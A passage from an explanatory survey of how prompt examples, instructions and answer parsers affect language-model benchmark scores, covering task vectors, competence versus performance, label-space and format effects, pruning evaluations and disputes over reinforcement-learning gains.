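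The theory assumes that a model has learned its training text perfectly, and real models don't behave exactly like the ideal reasoner it describes. In the same experiments, enlarging a model from 12 to 16 layers raised its accuracy from 81.2% to 84.7%, although it predicted ordinary text no better. The theory doesn't explain this gain. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which roughly means that a Bayesian reasoner can't expect its own forecast to drift in a particular direction before new data arrive. The theory is probably best treated as an approximation. It explains why wrong labels can be harmless, but it doesn't allow for a model learning a truly new task from its prompt.

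### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) argue in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* that models use examples in two ways. In *task recognition*, a model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and labels, then relies on what it learned in training. Shuffling the labels among the examples would not hurt its performance. In *task learning*, the model learns a new mapping from the input-label pairs, which it could not do if the labels were shuffled.

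To separate recognition from learning, they tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models (the last two are open families from Meta) on 16 classification datasets in three conditions. The first used normal prompts with correct labels. The second kept those prompts but drew the labels at random, so that only recognition could help. The third removed any description of the task and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. The label for praise might be 0 in one prompt and 1 in the next, so a model had to learn from the examples what each label meant.

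With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, was about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With abstract labels, which replaced ordinary words with a made-up code, accuracy started lower but rose with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with abstract labels as with correct labels in ordinary words. The largest LLaMA model improved but was still less accurate with abstract labels.

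Learning was weaker on harder tasks. With abstract labels, accuracy rose much less for judging whether one sentence follows from another than for judging sentiment. The word "learning" also overstates some of these results. A model that works out that 1 stands for praise has learned what the label means, but its ability to tell praise from complaint still came from training. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might be translating the symbols back into concepts it already had, which would be an advanced kind of recognition.

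A harsher test gives a model examples that contradict what it learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in every example, so that good reviews were labeled "negative" and bad ones "positive", but scored the answers against the original labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have fallen to 9.7% if the model had followed the swapped labels perfectly, so the model followed them most of the time. Small models largely ignored the swapped labels, and the accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance.

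Instruction tuning made models less likely to follow examples with swapped labels. Given such examples, Google's PaLM chose the correct label as little as 31% of the time, while the instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never did worse than guessing. Flan-PaLM was also better than PaLM at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest version. Instruction tuning seems to have improved both the models' ability to learn labels from examples and their use of what the labels mean, and to have made them favor meaning when the two conflict.

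These results partly settle the dispute about labels. A small model benefits mostly from recognising the task, so many label errors don't affect it, while a large model does use the mapping from inputs to labels. But in an ordinary benchmark the mapping agrees with what the label words mean, so a gain from correctly labelled examples doesn't show whether the model relied on recognising the task or on the mapping. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces most of the gain in four instruction-tuned models to the label set and the answer format.

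### Carrying a task from one prompt to another

Researchers have also looked inside models for a description of the task. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token. If the model condenses its examples into such a description, researchers should be able to copy it from these vectors into a run without examples.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, did this for 18 simple tasks, such as giving a country's capital or the plural of a noun. One of their prompts matches fruits and vegetables to colors:

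```
Apple -> Red
Lime -> Green
Plum ->
```

They ran the model on the prompt and saved the vector at the last arrow, after one of the middle layers. They then ran the model on "Corn ->" alone and replaced the vector at its arrow with the saved one. This second prompt contained no examples, and the saved vector came from a prompt about plums. Across LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. Without the saved vector, they reached only 10–20%.

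The vector can override the examples. Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector from another. When the examples showed verbs changed to the past tense and the vector came from prompts for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced such vectors to particular attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one token to another. They gave the model examples with shuffled labels to make the task hard to infer. Then they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on correctly labelled prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In GPT-J, they added up the average outputs of the ten most effective heads to get the task's *function vector*.

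Adding it about a third of the way through the layers had a large effect on prompts without examples. These are averages over six tasks:

| Model | No examples | No examples, function vector added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model answers correctly with ten examples. The 83.8% is the share of those questions that Llama 2 70B also answers correctly with the vector in place of the examples. The model's accuracy with the vector on all questions would be lower.

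The vector holds more than a list of likely answers. Replacing it with a substitute that favored the same 100 top words cut accuracy at giving opposites from 48.2% to 4.8%. Accuracy at naming capital cities fell only from 83.2% to 58.1%, so the list of likely answers accounted for much of the vector's effect on that task.

Both experiments are strong evidence that the knowledge was already in the models. The vectors came from prompts about other words, so they contained no information about the question being tested. If a model names the right capital after someone adds a general "capital city" vector, the name must come from the model's weights. But the tasks were short and mostly needed one-word answers, and the models were base models from 2023 or earlier. The prompts without examples also had no instruction. A model given only "Corn ->" has almost no chance of producing the intended kind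 of answer, so the very low starting scores exaggerate how much examples would add to a normal zero-shot prompt.

Nobody has fully explained how a model forms or uses task vectors. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that separate attention heads handle task recognition and task learning, the two processes that Pan and colleagues distinguish. Removing the recognition heads made task recognition collapse, while removing the learning heads mainly lowered accuracy.

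### Do instructions do the same job?

If an instruction and a set of examples left a model in the same internal state, examples would add nothing to a clear instruction. Min and colleagues guessed that instructions and examples have largely the same role. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* by extracting function vectors from both kinds of prompt, using about 50 simple tasks and Llama and OLMo 2 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

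In the best models, adding a vector derived from instructions to a prompt with neither instructions nor examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Instructions and examples relied mostly on different attention heads to produce their vectors. The 20 most important heads for each had seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one. Some of that benefit may come from the larger change to the model's activations, since adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models.

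Instruction vectors were weaker in most base models. In OLMo 2, they improved after training on instructions and answers, and again after training on people's preferences. Vectors from examples already worked well in the base model. Davidson and colleagues conclude that inferring a task from examples may be more basic to language models, and that later training adds another way to infer it. This fits the common practice of giving examples to base models and instructions to instruction-tuned ones. Three of the base models improved a lot when they received an instruction vector from their instruction-tuned version, so they could do the tasks but made poor use of the instruction.

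Davidson and colleagues left out a few classification tasks that require the model to know the expected answer format, because examples make the format clear and a short instruction may not. Their study therefore omits some of the tasks where a lack of examples is most likely to lower scores.

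## How can a misread instruction be told apart from missing knowledge?

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because infants and animals often can't show what they know. Psychologists therefore distinguish *competence*, what a creature knows, from *performance*, what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that tests of machines need the same distinction, and gives two examples. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they know nothing about gravity or only that they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The babies looked longer at the floating objects, as if surprised. Similarly, chimpanzees may fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers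 taught sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised by people. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

In both cases, researchers removed an obstacle and tested again. The babies then succeeded, so their hands had been the problem. Nim still failed, which is better evidence than chimpanzees' failure to speak that they lack the competence for language. A tester can do the same with a language model by removing possible obstacles, such as a vague instruction or a strict parser, and checking whether the score improves. If the model still fails, that doesn't prove it lacks the knowledge, because there may be an obstacle nobody has thought of.

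### Four cheap tests

The easiest test is to read some of the outputs that scored zero. Long and colleagues print a few from their zero-shot tests. When a prompt asked what type of news an article was, one model answered "Politics", but the dataset's only labels were world, sports, business, and science and technology. Another prompt asked for the type of the question "What county is Modesto, California in?", and the model called it a factoid question. The dataset has a label "location", but the prompt never mentioned it, so a person would probably have failed too. Reading outputs is less useful when the whole output is one wrong letter.

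The next easiest check is to score the stored outputs again with a more tolerant parser, which doesn't require running the model again. Sánchez and colleagues did this with light repairs that raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 14 points. But a tolerant parser can make new mistakes. If it takes the first label word it finds, it will label "I wouldn't call this negative, it's positive" as negative.

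A tester can also rewrite the instruction to list the labels and describe the format. If the score recovers, the model had the knowledge. Simply rewording the instruction can also show whether phrasing affects the score, since the questions stay the same. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) collected instructions for 75 tasks from 36 graduate students in language processing. It found that three families of instruction-tuned models, Flan, Alpaca and T0, consistently did worse with phrasings that were not in their training data.

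Adding solved examples usually makes the instruction even clearer, but a higher score is then harder to interpret because the examples may also have taught the model something. It helps to use examples that can't teach the task, such as 1+1 with a boxed answer for a competition mathematics test, or real inputs with random labels.

### Checking comprehension separately

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gave models familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules, such as addition in base 9. Base 9 has no digit 9, so 10 comes right after 8, and 27 + 26 = 54. A model that answers 53 may have ignored the words "base 9" and added in base 10, or it may have understood the rule and made a mistake. The paper therefore tested comprehension with separate questions.

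Their *comprehension check* describes the rule the same way but asks a much easier question, whose answer shows which rule the model is using. For base 9, they asked which number comes next. After 18, the answer is 20 in base 9 and 19 in base 10. GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right, but only 23.4% of two-digit sums, or 38.6% when the prompt told it to think step by step. A misread instruction is therefore unlikely to explain most of its errors. An early version of Claude got 47.5% on the check and 0.2% on the sums, so its failure on the sums could come from misreading, inability or both.

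Wu and colleagues got a clearer result with chess. They swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether four-move openings were legal. GPT-4 always identified the new starting positions correctly. But with step-by-step prompting, its accuracy on the openings fell from 87.8% under the normal rules to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In one programming task, the prompt given to GPT-3.5 described a language identical to Python except that it counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. GPT-3.5 got 97.1% of simple list questions right in ordinary Python but 21.3% in the altered language. Its low score on harder programs in the altered language (9.7%) is therefore weak evidence about its ability to work them out.

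Passing a check doesn't guarantee that the model applies the rule to the harder question. Wu and colleagues also admit that they relied on intuition to decide what counts as an easier question. And the base-9 result becomes more puzzling when the prompt contains solved sums with their working. These are GPT-4's scores on two-digit addition, in percent:

| Examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
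|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 mostly understood what base 9 was, yet sixteen examples raised its score by 50 points. Neither misreading nor missing knowledge describes this well. It knew the rule and could add, but it seems to have needed to see the two combined. (The drop with one example in bases 11 and 16 may have to do with their use of letters as digits, which is Wu and colleagues' guess.)

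### Splitting the gain from examples

These tests show whether a score recovers, but several causes may be at work at once. Long and colleagues devised a way to measure how much each one contributes to the gain from examples. They run every question with and without examples and sort the outputs into three classes. Suppose the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the allowed labels are "entailment" and "non-entailment":

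| Class | Meaning | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Out of space (O) | The answer isn't an allowed label, even in other words | "The sentences are related" |
| In space, out of format (F) | The answer means an allowed label, but the parser doesn't recognise the wording | "no-entailment" |
| In space, in format (R) | The parser can read it | "not entail" |

In this case, the parser's list of accepted wordings includes "not entail" but not "no-entailment". Only outputs in class R can count as correct.

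Let N be the number of questions. Write n(O→R) for the number of questions whose output was in class O without examples and is in class R, and correct, with them. Write n(R→O) for the number that were in class R and correct without examples but fall into class O with them. The same notation works for F. The three parts of the gain are

$$\text{label space} = \frac{n(O \to R) - n(R \to O)}{N}$$

$$\text{format} = \frac{n(F \to R) - n(R \to F)}{N}$$

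$$\text{discrimination} = \frac{n(\text{wrong} \to \text{right}) - n(\text{right} \to \text{wrong})}{N}$$

where the last formula counts only questions whose outputs are readable both times. Discrimination is the part that reflects better answers.

Here is an invented test with 1,000 questions, in which every output becomes readable once the prompt contains examples:

| Class without examples | Questions | Correct without examples | Correct with examples | Gain in points |
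|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of space | 150 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| In space, out of format | 200 | 0 | 150 | 15 |
| Readable | 650 | 450 | 460 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 710 | 26 |

With examples, the score rises from 45% to 71%. Most of this gain does not show that the model got better at the task, because 25 of the 26 points come from outputs that the parser could not credit before. The remaining point is a net figure, so the model might have corrected 40 answers and spoiled 30 others.

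Long and colleagues applied this to nine classification datasets, which covered sentiment, inference between sentences, paraphrases, hate speech and topics. They put five randomly chosen examples in each prompt and tested four instruction-tuned models from 2023, all of them now old. The first two columns of figures are accuracies in percent, and the others are points gained:

| Model | Zero-shot | Five examples | Label space | Format | Discrimination |
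|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 54.5 | 72.9 | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 58.9 | 73.3 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 73.3 | 8.7 | 1.6 | −1.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 57.1 | 73.9 | 10.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

(Llama 2's figures leave out the two hate speech datasets, where its safety training got in the way.)

The label set and the format account for nearly all of the measured gain in every model. However, the exact figures are somewhat doubtful, because the formulas require the three parts to add up to the whole gain, and the published parts often don't. On pairs of medical questions, for example, ChatGPT gained 42 points, but its parts add up to 29. The split is better read as a rough proportion.

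The TREC dataset also has a large effect on the averages. Its task is to classify questions by type, and its labels, such as "description and abstract concept", are hard to guess. Mistral scored 6% on TREC without examples and 65% with them, and its label-space gain was 57 points. Excluding TREC would lower Mistral's average label-space gain from 8.7 points to 2.6.

Many answers can change even when the discrimination score is near zero. Among ChatGPT's outputs that were readable both with and without examples, 13.1% went from wrong to right when examples were added and 10.4% went from right to wrong. Some of these changes may be noise, because the models picked tokens at random in proportion to their probability and could have changed some answers even with the same prompt. ChatGPT's discrimination gain also depended on the choice of examples, rising from 0.9 to 4.2 points when Long and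 colleagues picked the ones most similar to each question.

The biggest weakness of the zero-shot baseline is that its instructions mostly didn't list the labels. Long and colleagues tested this directly by adding them, for instance by telling the model to choose between "entailment" and "non-entailment". Accuracy in percent was:

| Model | Zero-shot | Labels listed, no examples | Five examples | Both |
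|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 54.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 | 73.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 58.9 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 74.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 57.1 | 63.2 | 73.9 | 74.8 |

For three of the four models, a better instruction did about as well as five examples. This is stronger evidence than the three-way split because it doesn't depend on how anyone classified the outputs. Llama 2, the exception, had trouble following even the detailed instruction. Listing the labels raised its share of readable outputs from 76% to 87%, while examples raised it to 97%.

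### How much of the gain is luck?

A newly readable answer can be correct by chance. If the invented test had two labels, a model that guessed on all 350 newly readable questions would get about 175 right. Its score would rise by about 17.5 points even if it knew nothing about those questions, and the formulas would attribute the whole rise to the label space and the format.

The model in the table got 250 of the 350 right. If it knew k of the answers and guessed the rest, then

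$$k + \frac{350-k}{2} = 250$$

which gives k = 150. Of the 25 points, 15 would then come from knowledge and 10 from luck. The same sum for the 650 outputs that were readable from the start, 450 of them correct, gives 250 known answers. The model therefore knew about 43% of the answers that the parser had missed and 38% of the others. In this case the parser really was hiding knowledge.

Figures from Long and colleagues allow a similar check on RTE and WNLI, two datasets that test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. On RTE, about 30% of ChatGPT's outputs became readable when examples were added, and the label-space and format gains totaled 23 points, so roughly three quarters of those outputs were correct. On WNLI, about 20% became readable but the gain was only 9 points, so fewer than half of those outputs were correct, which is no better than guessing. However,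 WNLI has only 71 questions, so that 20% is about 14 outputs.

A model's accuracy can rise by 30 points almost entirely because it learns which answers are allowed. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, instruction-tuned a small model, T5-large, on a large collection of tasks and tested it on others. With one training item per task, the share of its classification outputs that were valid labels rose from 27% to 97%, and its accuracy rose from 12.8% to about 43%. Picking a valid label at random scored 42.6%. Training on 200 items per task raised the model's accuracy to 52%. Instruction tuning isn't the same as putting examples in a prompt, so the result carries over to prompting only by analogy.

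Kung and Peng also compared T0, an older instruction-tuned model, with TK-Instruct, their version of T5-large trained on ten items per task. T0 scored 34.0% on classification and TK-Instruct scored 44.3%. Only 65% of T0's outputs were valid labels, so Kung and Peng restricted both models to generate only valid labels. T0's score then rose to 51.3% and TK-Instruct's to 47.1%, which put T0 ahead.

Random guessing could account for most of T0's 17-point gain. If a random valid label is right 42.6% of the time, replacing the 35% of T0's outputs that were invalid with random valid labels would add about 15 points. Still, T0 probably does belong above TK-Instruct, because before the restriction it was correct on about 53% of its valid outputs, compared with 46% for TK-Instruct. This comparison excludes the invalid outputs, but it would be misleading if T0 gave valid labels mainly on the easier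 tasks.

### When a model does a different task

Besides not knowing the labels or the format, a model can misread an instruction and do a different task, while still answering in a readable form. Neither a tolerant parser nor Long and colleagues' method would reveal the misreading, because the output would count as a wrong answer.

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, designed a test that detects misread instructions. Each item had two sentences and a yes-or-no question. In one item, the first sentence explained that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the second claimed that a female rabbit is a buck. The question was whether the two sentences had a lot of words in common, so the correct answer was yes. But language models have often had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and a model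 that answered that question instead would correctly answer no.

Webson and colleagues chose every item with such a misleading instruction so that the two tasks had opposite answers. A "no" then suggests the model did inference instead of what it was told to do. The 194 items included controls with normal instructions, irrelevant remarks or no instruction. The researchers gave the items to people recruited online and to four models. Each person saw one test item before any others and got no feedback, to keep the human test as close to zero-shot as possible.

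People mostly did the task they were told to. T0++ and Flan-T5, two instruction-tuned models with 11 billion parameters, tended to do inference whatever the instruction, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 was closer to people, but its results varied a lot between instructions. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people never gave the inference answer, while GPT-4 and T0++ always did, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 did 60% of the time.

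When the instruction was an irrelevant remark, people also tended to do inference, which they seem to treat as the natural thing to do with two sentences. When the remark was a complaint about the inflections of Middle English, people gave the inference answer 79% of the time, and the models 67% to 83%. Falling back on a likely task is therefore sensible when the instruction is no help, but the models made the mistake of doing it when the instruction was clear.

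However, this design can mistake poor performance for a misread instruction. A model that correctly tries to compare the words in two sentences but does it badly will also answer "no", as if it had done inference. Webson and colleagues used easy items to make this unlikely, and ran controls to confirm that their human participants could do the tasks. They also studied only one fallback task, which models may default to more readily than most. Items on which the two tasks have opposite answers are still useful to any tester who suspects a particular misreading, because on ordinary items a model can do the wrong task and still get the right answer.

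### Measuring knowledge without an instruction

When testing knowledge of language itself, a tester can often avoid the risk of a misread instruction by giving none and reading the model's probabilities instead. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". If the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word, it has the right subject-verb agreement. The tester could also quote the words in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that did this perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but the prompt also requires it to understand the question and report its own prediction.

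Hu and Levy compared prompting with direct measurement of a model's probabilities on six models, three Flan-T5 models and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The tests covered word prediction, grammar and the plausibility of events, such as whether an archer is more likely to release an arrow or an interview. Direct measurement generally did as well as prompting or better. The less a prompt resembled plain word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct ones. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. They suggest treating a model's probabilities for sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance.

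Comparing the probabilities a model assigns works well for grammar because a tester can use two sentences that differ in one word, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". It is less convincing for factual or mathematical questions, where a likely phrase may not be a likely answer. Companies can also withdraw access to the probabilities, and OpenAI removed much of it for one of its models.

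If prompts hide more knowledge in some models than in others, they also distort comparisons. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrow the term *task demands* from child psychology for difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each ability. To test reasoning, they had the models write the answer or, in the less demanding method, checked whether the models gave the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. To test word prediction and grammar, they asked the models a question about the text or read the models' probabilities directly.

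For yes-or-no results, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the methods in log odds. If p is the accuracy with the easier method and q with the harder one, the gap is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Suppose a small model gets 60% with the easier method and 20% with the harder one, and a large model gets 90% and 80%. The gap between methods, in log-odds, is 1.79 for the small model and 0.81 for the large one, so the small model looks further behind with the harder method. Hu and Frank found this pattern in all four areas they tested, and it was statistically significant in all but one, a set of trick questions such as "A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. How much is the coat?" The tempting answer is $3, but the correct one is $1.50. The Pythia models, which had far less training data than the rest, mostly didn't show the pattern.

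Guessing is a problem here too, because it can produce a gap when there is no hidden ability. On the trick questions, the easier method compares only the correct answer with the tempting one, so a model that knows nothing would score about 50%. The same model would almost never write the correct answer. If it wrote the correct answer 1% of the time, its gap would be 4.60, far larger than the small model's. The grammar and word prediction results avoid this problem because chance helps both methods equally. Word prediction is the best evidence (p = 0.005), since the grammar result was only just significant (p = 0.046).

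Hu and Frank also followed OLMo 7B through its training. Its direct word predictions improved quickly and then levelled off, while its answers to a prompt asking for the next word kept improving for much longer.

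## How large is the shortfall, and which models show it?

Measured zero-shot shortfalls range from nothing to tens of points, and some of the large ones come from a mismatch between the prompt and the parser. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found such a mismatch in GSM8K. The study tested instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, along with Ministral 8B and two older models. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The few-shot prompts also contained worked solutions that ended with "So the answer is" and a number.

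### A parser that took the last number

The testing framework ignored the box and took the last number in the output. Suppose a model correctly works out that a farmer earns 18 dollars a day, and ends with this (invented) sentence:

```
She earns \boxed{18} dollars a day by selling 9 eggs.
```

The parser reads 9 and marks the answer wrong. A worked solution that ends "So the answer is 18" makes the model more likely to put its answer at the end, where this parser reads it. Few-shot prompts therefore scored consistently higher than zero-shot ones. When Cheng and colleagues changed the parser to read the boxed answer in zero-shot outputs, zero-shot scored higher than every few-shot setting.

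That comparison was uneven because they used the better parser only on the zero-shot outputs. In later tests they used the corrected scoring for all outputs and tried seven ways of choosing eight examples. For strong models such as Qwen2.5-72B, zero-shot matched or beat few-shot in most cases on both GSM8K and MATH. Some few-shot prompts scored higher on GSM8K, but by only about 0.2 points, or roughly three of its 1,319 questions.

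Cheng and colleagues tested which part of an example had helped under the original parser by masking the examples with "xxx" in stages. They masked the question first, then also the worked solution, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Scores fell at each step, but stayed above the zero-shot level until the closing phrase was masked too. At least that last part of the gain came from the answer format, as with Westerhoff and colleagues' boxed "1+1".

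Examples can change which questions a model gets right even when the shortfall is close to zero. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of these were the same questions. Its accuracy was about 86% both times, although 183 answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. The model always chose its most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

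After the correction, examples significantly improved the scores of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the examples supplied reasoning steps these models could not produce alone. They may be right, but the examples could also still have been helping with the format, since weak models sometimes leave out the box. Size isn't the only factor, because Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are much smaller than Llama 2 7B but newer, both did best without examples.

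### Format and accuracy in audio models

Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Demonstrations Fail*, measured format and accuracy separately, using models that take sound recordings as well as text. The models had to transcribe speech, recognise a speaker's emotion or gender, or answer questions about sounds. Each prompt also required an output format, such as all capitals, JSON or step-by-step reasoning. This is the share of outputs that followed the format, in percent:

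| Model | No examples | One example | Average over one to eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 40.1 | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 60.1 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| BLSP-Emo | 66.8 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.8 | 91.1 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 91.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 95.5 | 98.5 | 98.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.9 |

The zero-shot prompts already described the format, so a missing instruction can't explain the low figures in the first column. Phi-4-Multimodal ignored the stated format in about 40% of its outputs, and adding one example to the prompt nearly eliminated these errors. Qwen2-Audio also improved with one example but still broke the format in more than 40% of cases.

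The models' performance on the tasks hardly changed. Piao and colleagues extracted the answers before scoring them, so a correct answer could count even in the wrong format. Suppose instead that a benchmark gave credit only for correct answers in the right format, and that Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemini with thinking both answered 80% of the questions correctly, regardless of format. By the product formula, one example would raise Phi-4-Multimodal's score from 48% to 79% and Gemini's from 79% to 80%. The zero-shot scores would differ by 31 points even though both models answered equally many questions correctly.

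However, examples could not replace the instruction. When Piao and colleagues removed the description of the format and kept the examples, compliance fell from 98.9% to 71.4% for DeSTA2.5-Audio and from 99.9% to 78.8% for Gemini with thinking. Both models had followed the written instruction almost perfectly without examples.

### How much damage pruning does

Developers sometimes *prune* a model, which means removing some of its weights to make it cheaper to run. They then test it to see how much it has lost. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, pruned half of the weights of Qwen3-8B and had the original and the pruned model answer questions about short passages in several languages, with 200 questions per language. The table shows how many percentage points the pruned model was behind:

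| Language | No examples | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| Russian | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Arabic | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Bengali | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Telugu | 5.5 | 1.0 |

In Swahili, the measured damage was more than four times as large with no examples as with one. In Bengali, the example made little difference.

Unlike the GSM8K parser, the scoring rule here accepted any output that contained the correct answer. Other tests by Wen and colleagues suggest that pruning often made the correct answer only slightly less probable. When each model gave only its most probable answer, pruning lowered average accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%. When each model had ten random attempts per question, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. An example may be enough to make the correct answer the most probable one again.

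Another, simpler explanation may be that models sometimes answered in the wrong language. The instruction was in English for every language, while the passages and correct answers were in the language being tested. A model that answered a Swahili question in English would often get no credit, and a Swahili example would show it which language to use. Wen and colleagues say the example may have helped by clarifying the expected format or style.

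The zero-shot gap is closer to the loss users would notice, because people rarely put solved examples in their questions. The one-example gap is a better guide to how much the model has forgotten.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes successful outputs more likely. If the program reads only boxed answers, this training also teaches the model to box its answers. Part of the increase in its score after training can then come from better formatting but be mistaken for better reasoning.

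Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in a 2025 essay that this kind of error had inflated the results of popular papers. They examined seven papers and found that most had reported much lower scores for the models before training than official releases or standardized tests had. In several cases, the trained model scored below the official or standardized score of the model it started from. They suggested that better parsing, suitable sampling settings, equal output limits and few-shot prompts could produce the same improvement without training.

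One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even when it was trained with random rewards. Rewarding wrong answers added 24.6 points, and rewarding correct ones added 28.8. The paper put the model's score before this training at about 49%, but *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured it at 64.3% without examples. If 64.3% is the right starting point, random rewards added only about 6 points and correct ones about 14.

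But this subtraction uses scores from two different test setups. A reader of the essay objected that the evidence fitted two explanations equally well. A better setup might raise only the untrained model's score, which would shrink the gain, or it might add 15 points to every score, which would leave the gain unchanged. Testing both models in the same setup would show which explanation was right.

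Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They said their main point was to ask whether the training was improving reasoning if different test settings could raise accuracy. The reader concluded that the papers had provided too little evidence for confidence in their claims, which is a weaker criticism than saying the claims were wrong. That conclusion seems fair, given what the essay had shown.

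Chandak and colleagues also admitted that some of their comparisons were not fully fair, because the official Qwen scores came from few-shot prompts and some of the trained models' scores did not. They argued that training which claims to improve reasoning should at least beat a method that requires no training, such as adding examples to the prompt. This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether the training is worth doing, but measuring what the training changed requires using the same prompt before and after.

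Hochlehnert and colleagues had already tested three reinforcement-learning versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the original model in the same setup on MATH-500. The trained versions scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, still 12 to 15 points above the original's 64.3%. The researchers' parser was also designed to handle different ways of writing an answer, so formatting is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

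### Does an example help both models equally?

Later work tested the reader's flat-addition idea directly. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained small instruction-tuned models on GSM8K and tested each one before and after training with three prompts. One was the default prompt, one reworded it, and one added a single example. A strict parser accepted only a number after four hash signs, and a lenient one fell back on the last number in the output if it found no such answer. Scores are in percent and gains in percentage points:

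| Model | Prompt | Before, strict | After, strict | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Default | 11.1 | 75.4 | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Reworded | 54.4 | 74.5 | 20.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | One example | 55.5 | 72.3 | 16.8 | 3.6 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Default | 10.2 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 5.2 |
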